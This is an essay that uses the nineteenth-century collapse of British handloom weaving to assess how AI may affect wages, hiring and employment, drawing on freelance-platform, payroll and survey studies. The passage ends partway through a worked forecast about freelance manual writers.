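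The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 was meant to replace allowances for people able to work with a place in a workhouse. Maxwell quotes an old weaver who expected to end his days under the new system and felt he had not deserved it. If allowances had been keeping people in the trade, ending them should have made the number of weavers fall faster. Wood's figures do show a faster decline, from about 6% a year between 1831 and 1835 to 8% a year between 1835 and 1839. But factories were hiring quickly in those years, and many places in Lancashire were slow to apply the new law and went on paying relief to people in their homes, so the figures are weak evidence about the act's effect.

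### The Royal Commission of 1837–41

In July 1837 the Commons voted for a commission to investigate the weavers' condition. (*The Industrial Revolution* gives the date as 1839, when the first reports came out.) Poulett Thomson had opposed the commission because he thought no law could help and he expected an inquiry to raise hopes that Parliament would have to disappoint. In December Fielden complained that no commissioner had set out. The minister replied that the work would be slow because there were weavers in almost every county.

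The economist Nassau Senior chaired the commission. He had taken the leading role in the poor law inquiry of 1832–34, according to British History Online, and was unlikely to favour a minimum wage or more generous relief. Assistant commissioners reported on their districts in 1839 and 1840, and the final report followed in February 1841.

The commission advised weavers to find other work. One commissioner, quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, wrote that the weaver's best friends were those who would "advise and assist him" to move to another industry. William Hickson also called for the repeal of the corn laws and for a national system of education. Weavers had some reason to reconsider the mills, since *The Industrial Revolution* reports that by about 1840 ventilation and sanitation in factories had begun to compare well with those in cottages.

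This advice fitted the causes of the distress better than a minimum wage did, at least for plain cloth. If the power loom limited what hand weavers could earn, and there were too many weavers even at those earnings, most could become better off only by leaving the trade. But the advice was of little use to the old weavers whom Hickson pitied most, and the young ones were already leaving. Weavers between those ages needed the "assist" part, which meant money to refit a loom, move house or live on while they learned something else.

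Cunningham, writing with hindsight in *The Industrial Revolution*, agreed that the government was right not to interfere, because hand weaving was already doomed. That is a good reason not to prop up the trade, but it does not show that Parliament was right to spend so little on the weavers.

### How late the responses came

Payments for weaving peaked in September 1802, according to the parliamentary report of 1808. Weekly pay had fallen to half its 1806 level by about 1818, judging from Wood's figures and the rough estimate for 1815. The table shows when each response came relative to these two dates.

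| Response | Year | Years after the 1802 peak | Years after pay had halved | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration Act | 1800 | Before | Before | Employers evaded it |
| Minimum wage bill | 1808 | 6 | Before | Rose withdrew it the same day |
| Large-scale charity | 1826 | 24 | 8 | Prevented famine, for a time |
| Emigration plan | 1827 | 25 | 9 | The government dropped it |
| First select committee | 1834 | 32 | 16 | Led to a second committee |
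| Maxwell's bill | 1835 | 33 | 17 | The Commons refused it, 129 to 41 |
| Royal Commission's final report | 1841 | 39 | 23 | Advised weavers to leave the trade |

Parliament discussed weavers' pay repeatedly between 1800 and 1813, when few power looms were running and a minimum rate had its best chance of working. It rejected a minimum then, partly because members thought the distress was temporary. By the time three volumes of evidence showed that the decline was lasting, the power loom had made a minimum much more likely to put weavers out of work.

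The last inquiry was also slow compared with the change it was studying. If the number of weavers fell steadily between the years for which Wood gives figures, Britain had about 159,000 cotton handloom weavers when the Commons voted for the commission and about 107,000, a third fewer, when the commission finished and advised weavers to leave the trade.

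## What carries over to forecasts about AI and work

Forecasters can't use the weavers' history to predict how fast AI will change work, because it is a single case and the number of weavers took anywhere from 16 to 55 years to halve, depending on the starting date. But the history does show how some changes led to others, and under what conditions. For example, low wages kept the power loom out of Ulster's linen trade for decades. To apply this to AI, a forecaster has to ask whether anyone today could work as cheaply as an AI that does the same job.

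Four such mechanisms look relevant to cognitive automation, the use of AI for tasks that people do by thinking, reading, writing or programming.

### Pay can fall before employment does

British cotton weavers' pay had halved by about 1818, some twenty years before their number halved. Pay could fall first because manufacturers could change the price they paid for weaving whenever they gave out yarn, and because most weavers had no better job to go to.

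Online freelancers are the closest modern equivalent to the handloom weavers. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes Upwork, one of the world's largest freelance platforms, as a spot market, where clients post short projects and freelancers bid for them. A client who wants to pay less can offer less for the next project. Clients can also let a contract expire without paying severance, as Ramp's *AI's first substitution* points out.

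Some prices have fallen steeply. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. One described an unwritten rule in his community that nobody would design a logo for less than $5. Designers now charge $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. Overcrowding and the power loom similarly both contributed to the weavers' decline. Another freelancer's client justified a low offer by saying, "I can do this with AI, too." AI can therefore limit what clients will pay even when they never use it. Thirty interviews cannot show how common this is.

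Platform data show smaller changes. Xiang Hui and colleagues studied Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), freelancers in writing-related services got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less. Earnings per job therefore fell by about 3%, because of lower prices, smaller jobs or both.

For translators, the amount of work seems to have fallen before prices did. The same review describes a study of freelance translators up to October 2023, which found that they completed fewer tasks and earned less, but that prices did not change significantly. In 2024 the European Language Industry Survey, of 919 freelancers in 49 countries, recorded an overall fall in both work and prices for the first time.

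Agencies have also changed what they pay translators to do. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a subtitle translator says a big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video, but cut this to $1.50 when it began asking translators to correct machine translations. His hourly pay fell unless he could correct a minute of subtitles in less than 30% of the time it took to translate one.

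Freelancers in fields exposed to AI may also have become easier to replace. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) used Upwork contracts to test how well freelancers' profiles and hourly rates predicted demand for them. After ChatGPT's release, hourly rates became a stronger predictor in the job categories most exposed to AI, while the skills and experience listed in profiles became a weaker one.

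Clients are buying less freelance work as well. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used records from Ramp, a business payments company, to follow firms that bought work on freelance marketplaces in the first half of 2022. The marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2025, more than half of the firms were spending nothing on them.

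AI may not have caused the whole fall in freelance spending. Stevens chose firms that were buying freelance work in 2022, and some would have finished their projects and stopped anyway. The fall was largest at the firms that had relied most on freelancers, which would also happen if unusually high spending returned to normal.

Freelancers' pay and the amount of work they get have often fallen together, whereas the cotton trade kept giving out more yarn while weavers' pay collapsed. Generative AI and creative production work on Upwork looks more like the cotton trade. New contracts in that category rose by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell, according to 9am.works' *AI premium or AI discount*, which reports figures from Upwork's 2026 workforce index.

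#### Salaried staff

When demand for employees in an occupation falls, employers seem to respond by hiring fewer people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP to compare occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Employment of young workers differed greatly between occupations with high and low exposure, but base pay differed little.

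Even young recruits' starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure to AI, although employers can change a starting salary more easily than an existing one. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that pay may be slow to adjust. AI's effects on pay may also cancel out, since it can raise pay by removing a job's easy tasks and lower it by removing the expert ones. The data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

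*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026) found no effect of chatbot use on pay in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to official records. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours as of December 2024. An earlier version of the paper circulated in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

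The Danish result holds for daily users and for occupations with flexible pay, and most of the workers negotiate with their employers every year. Flexible pay alone is therefore not enough to make pay fall first. Freelancers also have to bid against one another for each job, which most employees do not. However, the study ends in 2024, so it does not measure the effect of the much more capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

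### An occupation can shrink by recruiting fewer people

Deaths, retirements and a lack of recruits could account for about 40% to 60% of the fall in cotton handloom weavers between 1831 and 1850. An occupation can shrink this way if employers need fewer beginners but still want experienced workers, and if the young people they turn away can do something else.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study, first released in August 2025, is the best-known evidence that AI is having this effect. The latest version covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. From November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest. The shortfall compared with the less exposed occupations is:

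1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19%

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, and young workers in those jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than before.

The gap on this measure has widened since July 2025, when it was 15%. That November, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a gap of 16%, but that figure is not comparable because they adjusted it for changes at individual firms.

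The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's AI model Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. This is the best sign in the data that AI is involved. Higher interest rates do not explain much. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists answered critics who had blamed interest rates, and the latest estimates hardly change after adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to those rates.

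Other checks weaken the result:

- **Education:** The most exposed fifth of occupations did 18% worse than the least exposed fifth for young workers. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this to 9%. In a second sample it falls from 19% to 6%, which could be chance. The adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at much of what people learn in formal education.
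- **Earlier trends:** The most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. Nearly half of the fall therefore only reversed a boom.
- **National data:** Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13% in the ADP records but only 2% in the government's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

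The national comparison is the most worrying of these, because it suggests that ADP's clients may not be typical. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) found mixed results in other public data. In government records from 21 states, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen about 16% by late 2025, relative to older workers and other industries. In a household survey, the fall was 12% by one method and 2% by another.

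Meng and Chen also found falls of 15% and 18% around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI, so a weak job market can evidently produce the same pattern. But exposed industries also cut older workers in those recessions, whereas their employment of older workers has held up this time.

#### Studies of firms that use AI

Results conflict even among studies that compare firms that use AI with firms that do not, which should give a clearer answer. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at American firms that adopted AI, mainly through slower hiring. They inferred adoption from job advertisements that listed AI skills, a method that may miss firms that only give their staff a chatbot.

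Humlum and Vestergaard, who surveyed workers, found a similar decline in early-career employment in Denmark's exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, studied 21,559 American firms. In the two years after adoption, firms that spent heavily on AI had about 10% more staff, and 12% more entry-level staff, than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. Light spenders showed no detectable change. Heavy spenders were already growing faster before they adopted AI, and the gains were concentrated in the information sector, so AI may not have caused all of the growth.

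These studies are good evidence against the idea that firms stop hiring juniors after buying AI, but weaker evidence about whole occupations. Factory weaving in British cotton grew quickly after 1820, so a study of firms with power looms would have found plenty of hiring. The people who lost work were handloom weavers in cottages, who worked for other manufacturers. Comparing users and non-users of AI also misses anything that affects both equally, such as a fall in the market price of their product.

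Evidence on unemployment is reassuring so far. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in the US household survey for June to August 2026, compared with earlier summers. Nor did their unemployment rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Hiring could still have fallen in particular occupations, because graduates who cannot get jobs exposed to AI may be taking other ones.

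Together, the studies suggest that hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI has weakened in the United States. They do not show how much of the change is due to AI, and the true gap is probably smaller than 19%.

#### Students and the pace of decline

Fewer students are enrolling in computer science in the United States, according to reports from October 2026, and they may already be reacting to AI. These students can choose another subject, whereas weavers' children often had no other work within reach. The students may be responding to news about AI as much as to job prospects, so the fall in enrolment is weak evidence that the jobs have gone.

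Fewer recruits take a long time to shrink an occupation. If careers last thirty years and workers' ages are evenly spread, the effect over the first thirty years is:

fall in the number of workers = cut in recruitment × years ÷ 30

A 20% cut in recruitment would leave an occupation 7% smaller after ten years, and a complete halt would leave it a third smaller. The number of handloom weavers fell by 44% in the eight years after 1831, which was possible only because many left the trade. Anyone forecasting that AI will halve an occupation within a decade therefore has to explain why experienced workers would leave or lose their jobs.

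The change is hard to see in national totals because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations. So the 19% shortfall comes to only about 1% of all the jobs in the data.

### Harder work lasts longer

Power looms took over plain cottons decades before patterned cloth, so some handloom weavers could still earn a living after others no longer could. This pattern should recur if a machine can do the easier parts of an occupation first and then keeps improving.

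Demand for freelancers has split in roughly this way. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises several platform studies. In one, demand for work that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell most for short jobs. Demand rose for skilled machine-learning programmers but fell for novices in the same kind of work. In another, job posts for writing and coding that AI could automate fell by 21% relative to posts for more manual work.

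Upwork's index shows a similar split in pay. Earnings from simple AI work fell 28% from a year earlier, while earnings from the most complex AI-assisted work rose 45%, according to 9am.works. Upwork (2026) based the index on its own platform data and a survey of 2,400 skilled American workers. The company makes money from skilled freelancing, so it has an interest in reporting that skilled freelancers are doing well.

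This kind of split can make an occupation look safe. In an invented example, 80 freelancers do simple work for $20 an hour and 20 do complex work for $60, so average pay is $28. AI then takes the work of 60 of the simple group and pushes the pay of the rest down to $15:

(20 × $15 + 20 × $60) ÷ 40 = $37.50

Average pay has risen by a third, although nobody got a rise and 60 people lost their work.

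Moving to harder work may also protect workers only temporarily. The Bangladeshi freelancer who described the collapse in logo prices had moved from graphic design to academic writing, which AI can also do. Another said that clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI before they get stuck. Freelancers can still do the hardest part, but only until AI can finish it.

Hui and colleagues' results suggest that the best-paid freelancers are not always the safest. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* reports that each extra 1% of past earnings went with a further 0.5% drop in job opportunities and a further 1.7% drop in monthly income. The finding that higher earners lost more is more believable than the size of the income drop, which cannot be right as stated because a freelancer who had earned 60% more than another would have lost practically all of their income.

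If the finding is right, work that is hard for people is not always hard for AI. In weaving, cloth that was hard for people to make was mostly hard for machines too, but an AI model may write an expensive advertisement as easily as a cheap one. Forecasters should therefore rank tasks by how well AI does them and how easily someone can check the result, rather than assume that well-paid work is safe from automation.

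### Low pay may not keep AI out

As handloom weavers' pay fell, manufacturers had less reason to buy power looms. Falling pay can have this effect only if the machine costs enough for a low-paid worker to compete with it.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, use a simple rule for when a firm will give a task to AI. The firm compares a person's pay with the cost of the computing plus the cost of having someone check and correct the result. AI is cheaper when hourly pay is above this level:

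break-even pay = computing cost ÷ (hours to do the task − hours to check it)

The table gives invented figures for a task that takes a person one hour, with computing that costs 50 cents.

| Time to check the result | Cost with AI if pay is $30 an hour | Break-even pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $10.50 | $0.75 |
| 54 minutes | $27.50 | $5.00 |
| 59 minutes | $30.00 | $30.00 |

If checking the AI's output takes 20 minutes, a worker would have to accept less than 75 cents an hour to be cheaper than AI. Cutting pay does little to help workers compete, because it also makes checking cheaper. Low pay protects workers only when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

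Relative to the wages it saved, the power loom cost much more than the computing in the first row of the table. In the early 1820s, the loom's capital cost alone was about 37% of those wages, while the computing costs 2.5% of what the firm saves on pay.

Stevens's estimates also suggest that AI is much cheaper than freelancers. For every dollar that the most exposed firms cut from freelance spending, they spent an extra 3 cents on AI, though his separate estimates for the two kinds of spending imply about 5 cents. For moderately exposed firms, the figure was 30 cents. These figures are probably too low, because they count only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic and leave out staff time. Some of the lost freelance work may also have been unrelated to AI. But even at 30 cents, a freelancer would have to cut prices by 70% to compete.

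The interviews with Bangladeshi freelancers are consistent with this. The freelancers were already charging only a few dollars for a logo, and one said that small tasks such as images and content ideas were now normally free.

Low pay can still delay the adoption of AI when AI is expensive to set up. Suppose a firm has 5,000 of the one-hour tasks a year, each needing 20 minutes of checking, and fitting AI into its systems costs $50,000 a year. If workers earn $30 an hour, AI saves $97,500 on the tasks, which more than covers that cost. At $15 an hour it saves only $47,500, so the firm would do better to keep its staff. Falling pay is therefore more likely to slow the adoption of AI in large firms with complicated systems than in the market for logos and short articles.

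### Indicators to watch

If these mechanisms hold, changes should appear first in freelance work and last among experienced employees. The indicators below are listed in the order they should change, though some changes may overlap.

1. **Freelance pay for a fixed task**, such as a logo or a minute of subtitles. Project prices can mislead if projects get longer. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), hourly rates for AI-related and other jobs differed by only about 1.5% after adjustment, but AI-related contracts involved about 41% more hours.
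2. **The amount of freelance work that clients buy.** This may fall before prices do, as it seems to have done in translation.
3. **Hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds for exposed jobs**, compared with hiring of the same age group for other jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks the related employment gap using ADP data. If the gap is real across the country, it should also become clear in government surveys.
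4. **Enrolment in courses that lead to exposed jobs.** This should follow hiring, because students need time to hear about the job market and change their plans.
5. **Salaries in exposed jobs**, first for new recruits and then for existing staff. Bonuses may move before base pay.
6. **Layoffs of experienced workers.** Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. If layoffs rise widely while junior hiring holds up, the idea that occupations shrink mainly through a lack of recruits is wrong.
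7. **Jobs at new firms.** Esposito and Zhang find that payroll statistics pick up cuts at existing firms quickly but record much of the new work late. American firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later had 42% of payroll jobs by 1998, so early counts of the jobs lost to AI may make the net loss look too large.

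## What does not carry over

People use the handloom weavers to support two opposite forecasts about AI, both of which depend on premises that are at least partly false. One is that weaving took fifty years to mechanise, so AI will take decades to change work. The other is that the power loom ruined the weavers, so AI will ruin office workers.

The slow forecast needs four:

1. **Weaving took about fifty years.** This is true only if one counts from Cartwright's first patent. Counting from the start of rapid diffusion gives sixteen years.
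2. **AI is now where the power loom was in 1785.** This is false. Cartwright's loom was useless to manufacturers, while a quarter of American businesses already use AI.
3. **Whatever slowed the power loom will slow AI too.** This is partly false, because nobody has to build a mill to use AI.
4. **Workers are safe until the machine has replaced most of them.** This is false. Weavers' pay had halved by about 1818, while their number was still growing.

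The gloomy forecast also needs four:

1. **The power loom ruined the weavers.** This is partly true. It probably kept them poor after 1820, but most of the earlier fall in pay had other causes.
2. **AI can take over a whole office job, as the power loom took over plain weaving.** This is not yet true of most office jobs, but it may become true soon.
3. **Employers can cut office workers' pay as easily as manufacturers cut piece rates.** This is roughly true of freelancers and false for most employees.
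4. **Office workers will have no other jobs to go to and little help.** This depends on how many occupations AI affects at once, and on what governments do.

### Software instead of looms and mills

In 1820, a power loom and its share of a mill cost about as much as an average hand weaver earned in two years. The manufacturer also had to wait for builders and machine-makers. An office already has computers, so it can start using AI the day it decides to. It also gets improvements to the AI without replacing its equipment, whereas the owner of an 1806 loom had to buy a new one to get the speed of an 1822 model.

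AI needs enormous amounts of capital, but technology companies build the data centres and rent out the computing. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related investment worldwide will exceed $1 trillion in 2026. A shortage of data centres could still make AI expensive or limit its use. But because firms can rent the computing, adoption should be much faster than the weavers' timeline suggests, especially among small firms that could never have built a mill.

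### Quick access, slow reorganisation

The polling company Gallup surveys American employees about their use of AI at work. The table combines figures from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and from *Artificial Intelligence*, a Gallup page that tracks the results.

| How often employees use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
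| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |

Comparisons of how fast AI and earlier technologies spread depend on the starting date, as they do for the power loom. Esposito and Zhang cite a different survey in which 45% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026. Computers took sixteen years from the first mass-market PCs of 1977 to reach a similar share of workers. Esposito and Zhang count from GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019 and conclude that AI took seven years. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gives less than four.

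Fewer businesses than workers report using AI. The share of businesses in the US Census Bureau's survey was 17% in November 2025 and has since risen to 25%, according to Lichtenberg. Older figures from the same survey, 3.7% in September 2023 and 10% in October 2025, are not comparable because the Census Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

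Lichtenberg writes that "another 28.2%" of establishments expect to use AI within six months, which would bring the total above half. The 28.2% almost certainly includes current users. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of businesses were using AI and 20% to 23% expected to be using it six months later. But AI use is now 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months ago, whereas in the first half of 2025 their predictions were about right.

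Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms were using AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. About 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment, but firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to report job losses. The 2% may therefore rise as AI spreads within firms that already use it.

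Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, far above the Census figure, probably because the questions and the mix of firms differed. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported that it had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

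Employees describe a similar gap between using AI and changing how they work. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done there. About 49% of employees work in such organisations, so the 14% is about 7% of all employees. This measure is strict because it leaves out people who agreed less strongly. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), the November report on Gallup's results, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in how much they collaborate.

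Software shows why faster work on one task may not speed up the whole job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Suppose a release takes ten weeks, and writing the code takes four of them. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the time for a release is:

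4 ÷ 2.8 + 6 = 7.4 weeks

The team now writes code almost three times as fast but can release only 35% more software (10 ÷ 7.4), because people still have to decide what to build, test it and get it approved.

People who test and approve AI's work could therefore do well for a while, as handloom weavers did when machines made yarn cheap.

### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known argument that reorganisation will stay slow is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think AI will be transformative in the way electricity was.

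A follow-up that September in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology divides the process into four steps. Developers build a model, they turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. For the power loom, the rough equivalents were Cartwright's patent, Horrocks's loom with a dressing machine, the first successful factories, and the end of putting-out.

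Better AI speeds up the first two steps, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what slows the other two lies outside the technology. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the problems with keeping it. In law, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help both sides fight harder without making the outcome better for society.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that having access to AI is different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% in a year. These examples are now old, and daily use of AI at work rose by more than half in the year after August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weaker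 about how quickly people adopt AI than about how quickly organisations change.

*ai is not normal technology*, a reply published in 2026, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. Even if that is right, it is not evidence of how fast firms reorganise.

A better objection is that automation may spread without old firms reorganising, because new firms can replace them. Power-loom weaving spread partly this way, since few of Preston's putting-out firms moved into a mill. A firm designed around AI could likewise undercut firms that are still deciding how to use it.

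Early evidence suggests that AI helps people start firms. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies of industries where founders could make most use of AI. One found that firm formation rose by more than 10%, and the other found a rise of about 20%. The new firms still need licences and customers who trust them, so starting a firm avoids only some of the obstacles.

### AI that helps to improve itself

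Mechanics raised the power loom's speed by only about 4% a year between 1803 and 1822. A faster loom did not help them design the next one. AI already does part of the work of developing AI, so each improvement can make the next one come sooner.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, gives the most prominent short forecast. It relies mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and his colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

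All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

The 2027 date comes from several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending developers' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but several use evidence from one company, so they are not independent. METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a speed-up of only 1.3 times, and if AI caused 80% of that, its contribution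 would be about 1.2 times.

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November update, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by now below 4%. These changes are a reason to treat any single date cautiously, but recent surprises have been toward faster progress.

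In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI developers were nowhere close to self-improving AI. METR's estimate makes that hard to defend. They also admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if developers achieved self-improvement, and Narayanan now says the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. But in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. On the same day as the AI Futures Project's update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will matter more than progress in AI.

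Both sides could be right about 2027, because one forecasts what AI will be able to do and the other forecasts what organisations will do with it. They disagree more about the years after that. AI that could do all office work could also do much of the reorganising of an office, such as rewriting software and training staff, but it could not grant itself a licence or change the law. Self-improvement should therefore bring forward forecasts of automation most for lightly regulated work that a customer can buy online, and least for heavily regulated work such as air traffic control.

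### Many occupations at once

The power loom took over one task in one industry. The Economist's employment figures imply that cotton handloom weavers were only about 3% of British workers in 1820. Esposito and Zhang cite a 2024 estimate that AI could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers. AI can affect a task without replacing the person who does it, but it has become far more capable since that estimate.

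This matters because it affects what other work people can find. If AI could do only bookkeeping, a bookkeeper could become a payroll clerk or an office manager. If it can do all three jobs, people from each will compete for whatever work is left, and pay for that work may fall too. The weavers had trouble finding other work even though the power loom had not touched most other trades. AI's breadth is therefore a reason to forecast lower pay, and it may keep people in a declining occupation for longer.

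Some of the work that remains comes from building data centres. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022, compared with 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI. But the construction work ends when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off copywriter cannot quickly become an electrician. The layoff figure also leaves out people whom companies never hired.

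Broad automation would do the most damage if it also came suddenly. In Esposito and Zhang's economic model, a 50% improvement in the efficiency of AI computing cuts the hours employers pay for by 4.6% if it arrives all at once. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only 0.23% at worst and recover in about seven years, because existing businesses have time to expand and new ones have time to open. The model does not include AI that can do nearly every office task, so losses could exceed 4.6%.

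### Exports and population

Handloom weavers kept their jobs for so long partly because the market for cotton cloth was growing so fast. If Britain's raw cotton imports had grown by 2% a year between 1821 and 1831, instead of by 85% over the decade, and hand weavers had still woven the same share of the cotton, the number needed in 1831 would have been:

1.02¹⁰ ÷ 1.85 = 66% of the actual number

A third of the weavers would have lost their work in the 1820s instead of the 1830s.

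In most office occupations, workers can't count on their market nearly doubling in ten years. However cheap accounting becomes, a company needs only one set of annual accounts. Employment in work like this should fall sooner after automation than it did in weaving. Software may be different, since many people would buy custom programs if they were cheap enough.

Britain's population was also growing quickly, which gave the trade customers and recruits. Populations in rich countries now grow slowly. That makes it harder for a market to expand, but it also means fewer young people need jobs, so an occupation can shrink further through retirement without anyone losing work.

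### Votes, unions and benefits

Unlike most weavers before 1824, workers in rich democracies can generally vote and join a union, and many can claim unemployment insurance. These protections make workers in a declining occupation less likely to become destitute, but they do not always save jobs.

A minimum wage can turn a fall in pay into a loss of jobs. Suppose an office worker earns $30 an hour and demand for the work falls so far that pay would drop to $12.30, the same 59% fall that the weavers saw between 1806 and 1820. If the legal minimum is $15, the employer cannot pay that little and will employ fewer people instead. Union contracts and the general reluctance to cut salaries also limit pay cuts and push employers towards cutting jobs. For employees, forecasters should expect a smaller fall in pay than the weavers suffered and an earlier fall in employment.

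Unemployment insurance gives people time to look for another job, and most weavers did not have that time. It may therefore help people leave a failing occupation sooner, though some will wait longer for their old kind of work to return. People in threatened occupations could also use their votes to slow automation itself, by persuading governments to require that a human does certain tasks.

Freelancers, whose pay most resembles the weavers' piece rate, have the fewest of the protections that weavers lacked. They can vote, but minimum wages generally do not cover those paid by the project, and ordinary unemployment insurance often excludes them. In the United States, competition law also makes it risky for independent contractors to agree on prices.

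### A worked forecast

In this invented example, 100,000 American freelancers write product manuals. They earned an average of $1,000 a week in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The question is when their pay will have halved and when half of them will have left the occupation.

#### Copying the weavers' dates

This method assumes that ChatGPT's release matches the power loom's first commercial success in 1806, and that freelancers' pay and number then fall at the same pace as the weavers' did. Weavers' pay had halved by about 1818, and their number had fallen to half its peak by about 1840. Freelancers' pay would therefore halve by about 2034 and their number by about 2056.

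Other starting dates are just as easy to defend. Esposito and Zhang date the AI breakthrough to 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet appeared. If 2012 corresponds to Cartwright's patent of 1785, pay halves in 2045 and the number of workers halves in 2067. If 2022, when ChatGPT was released, corresponds instead to 1824, when the power loom began to spread rapidly, the number of workers halves in 2038, but pay should already have halved in 2016.

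#### Keeping only the order of events

The second method assumes that pay falls before numbers do, as it did for weavers, but takes the speed from surveys of AI use. It needs these assumptions:

- AI becomes good enough to write the manuals by the time customers want to use it.
- Customers want the same number of manuals throughout.
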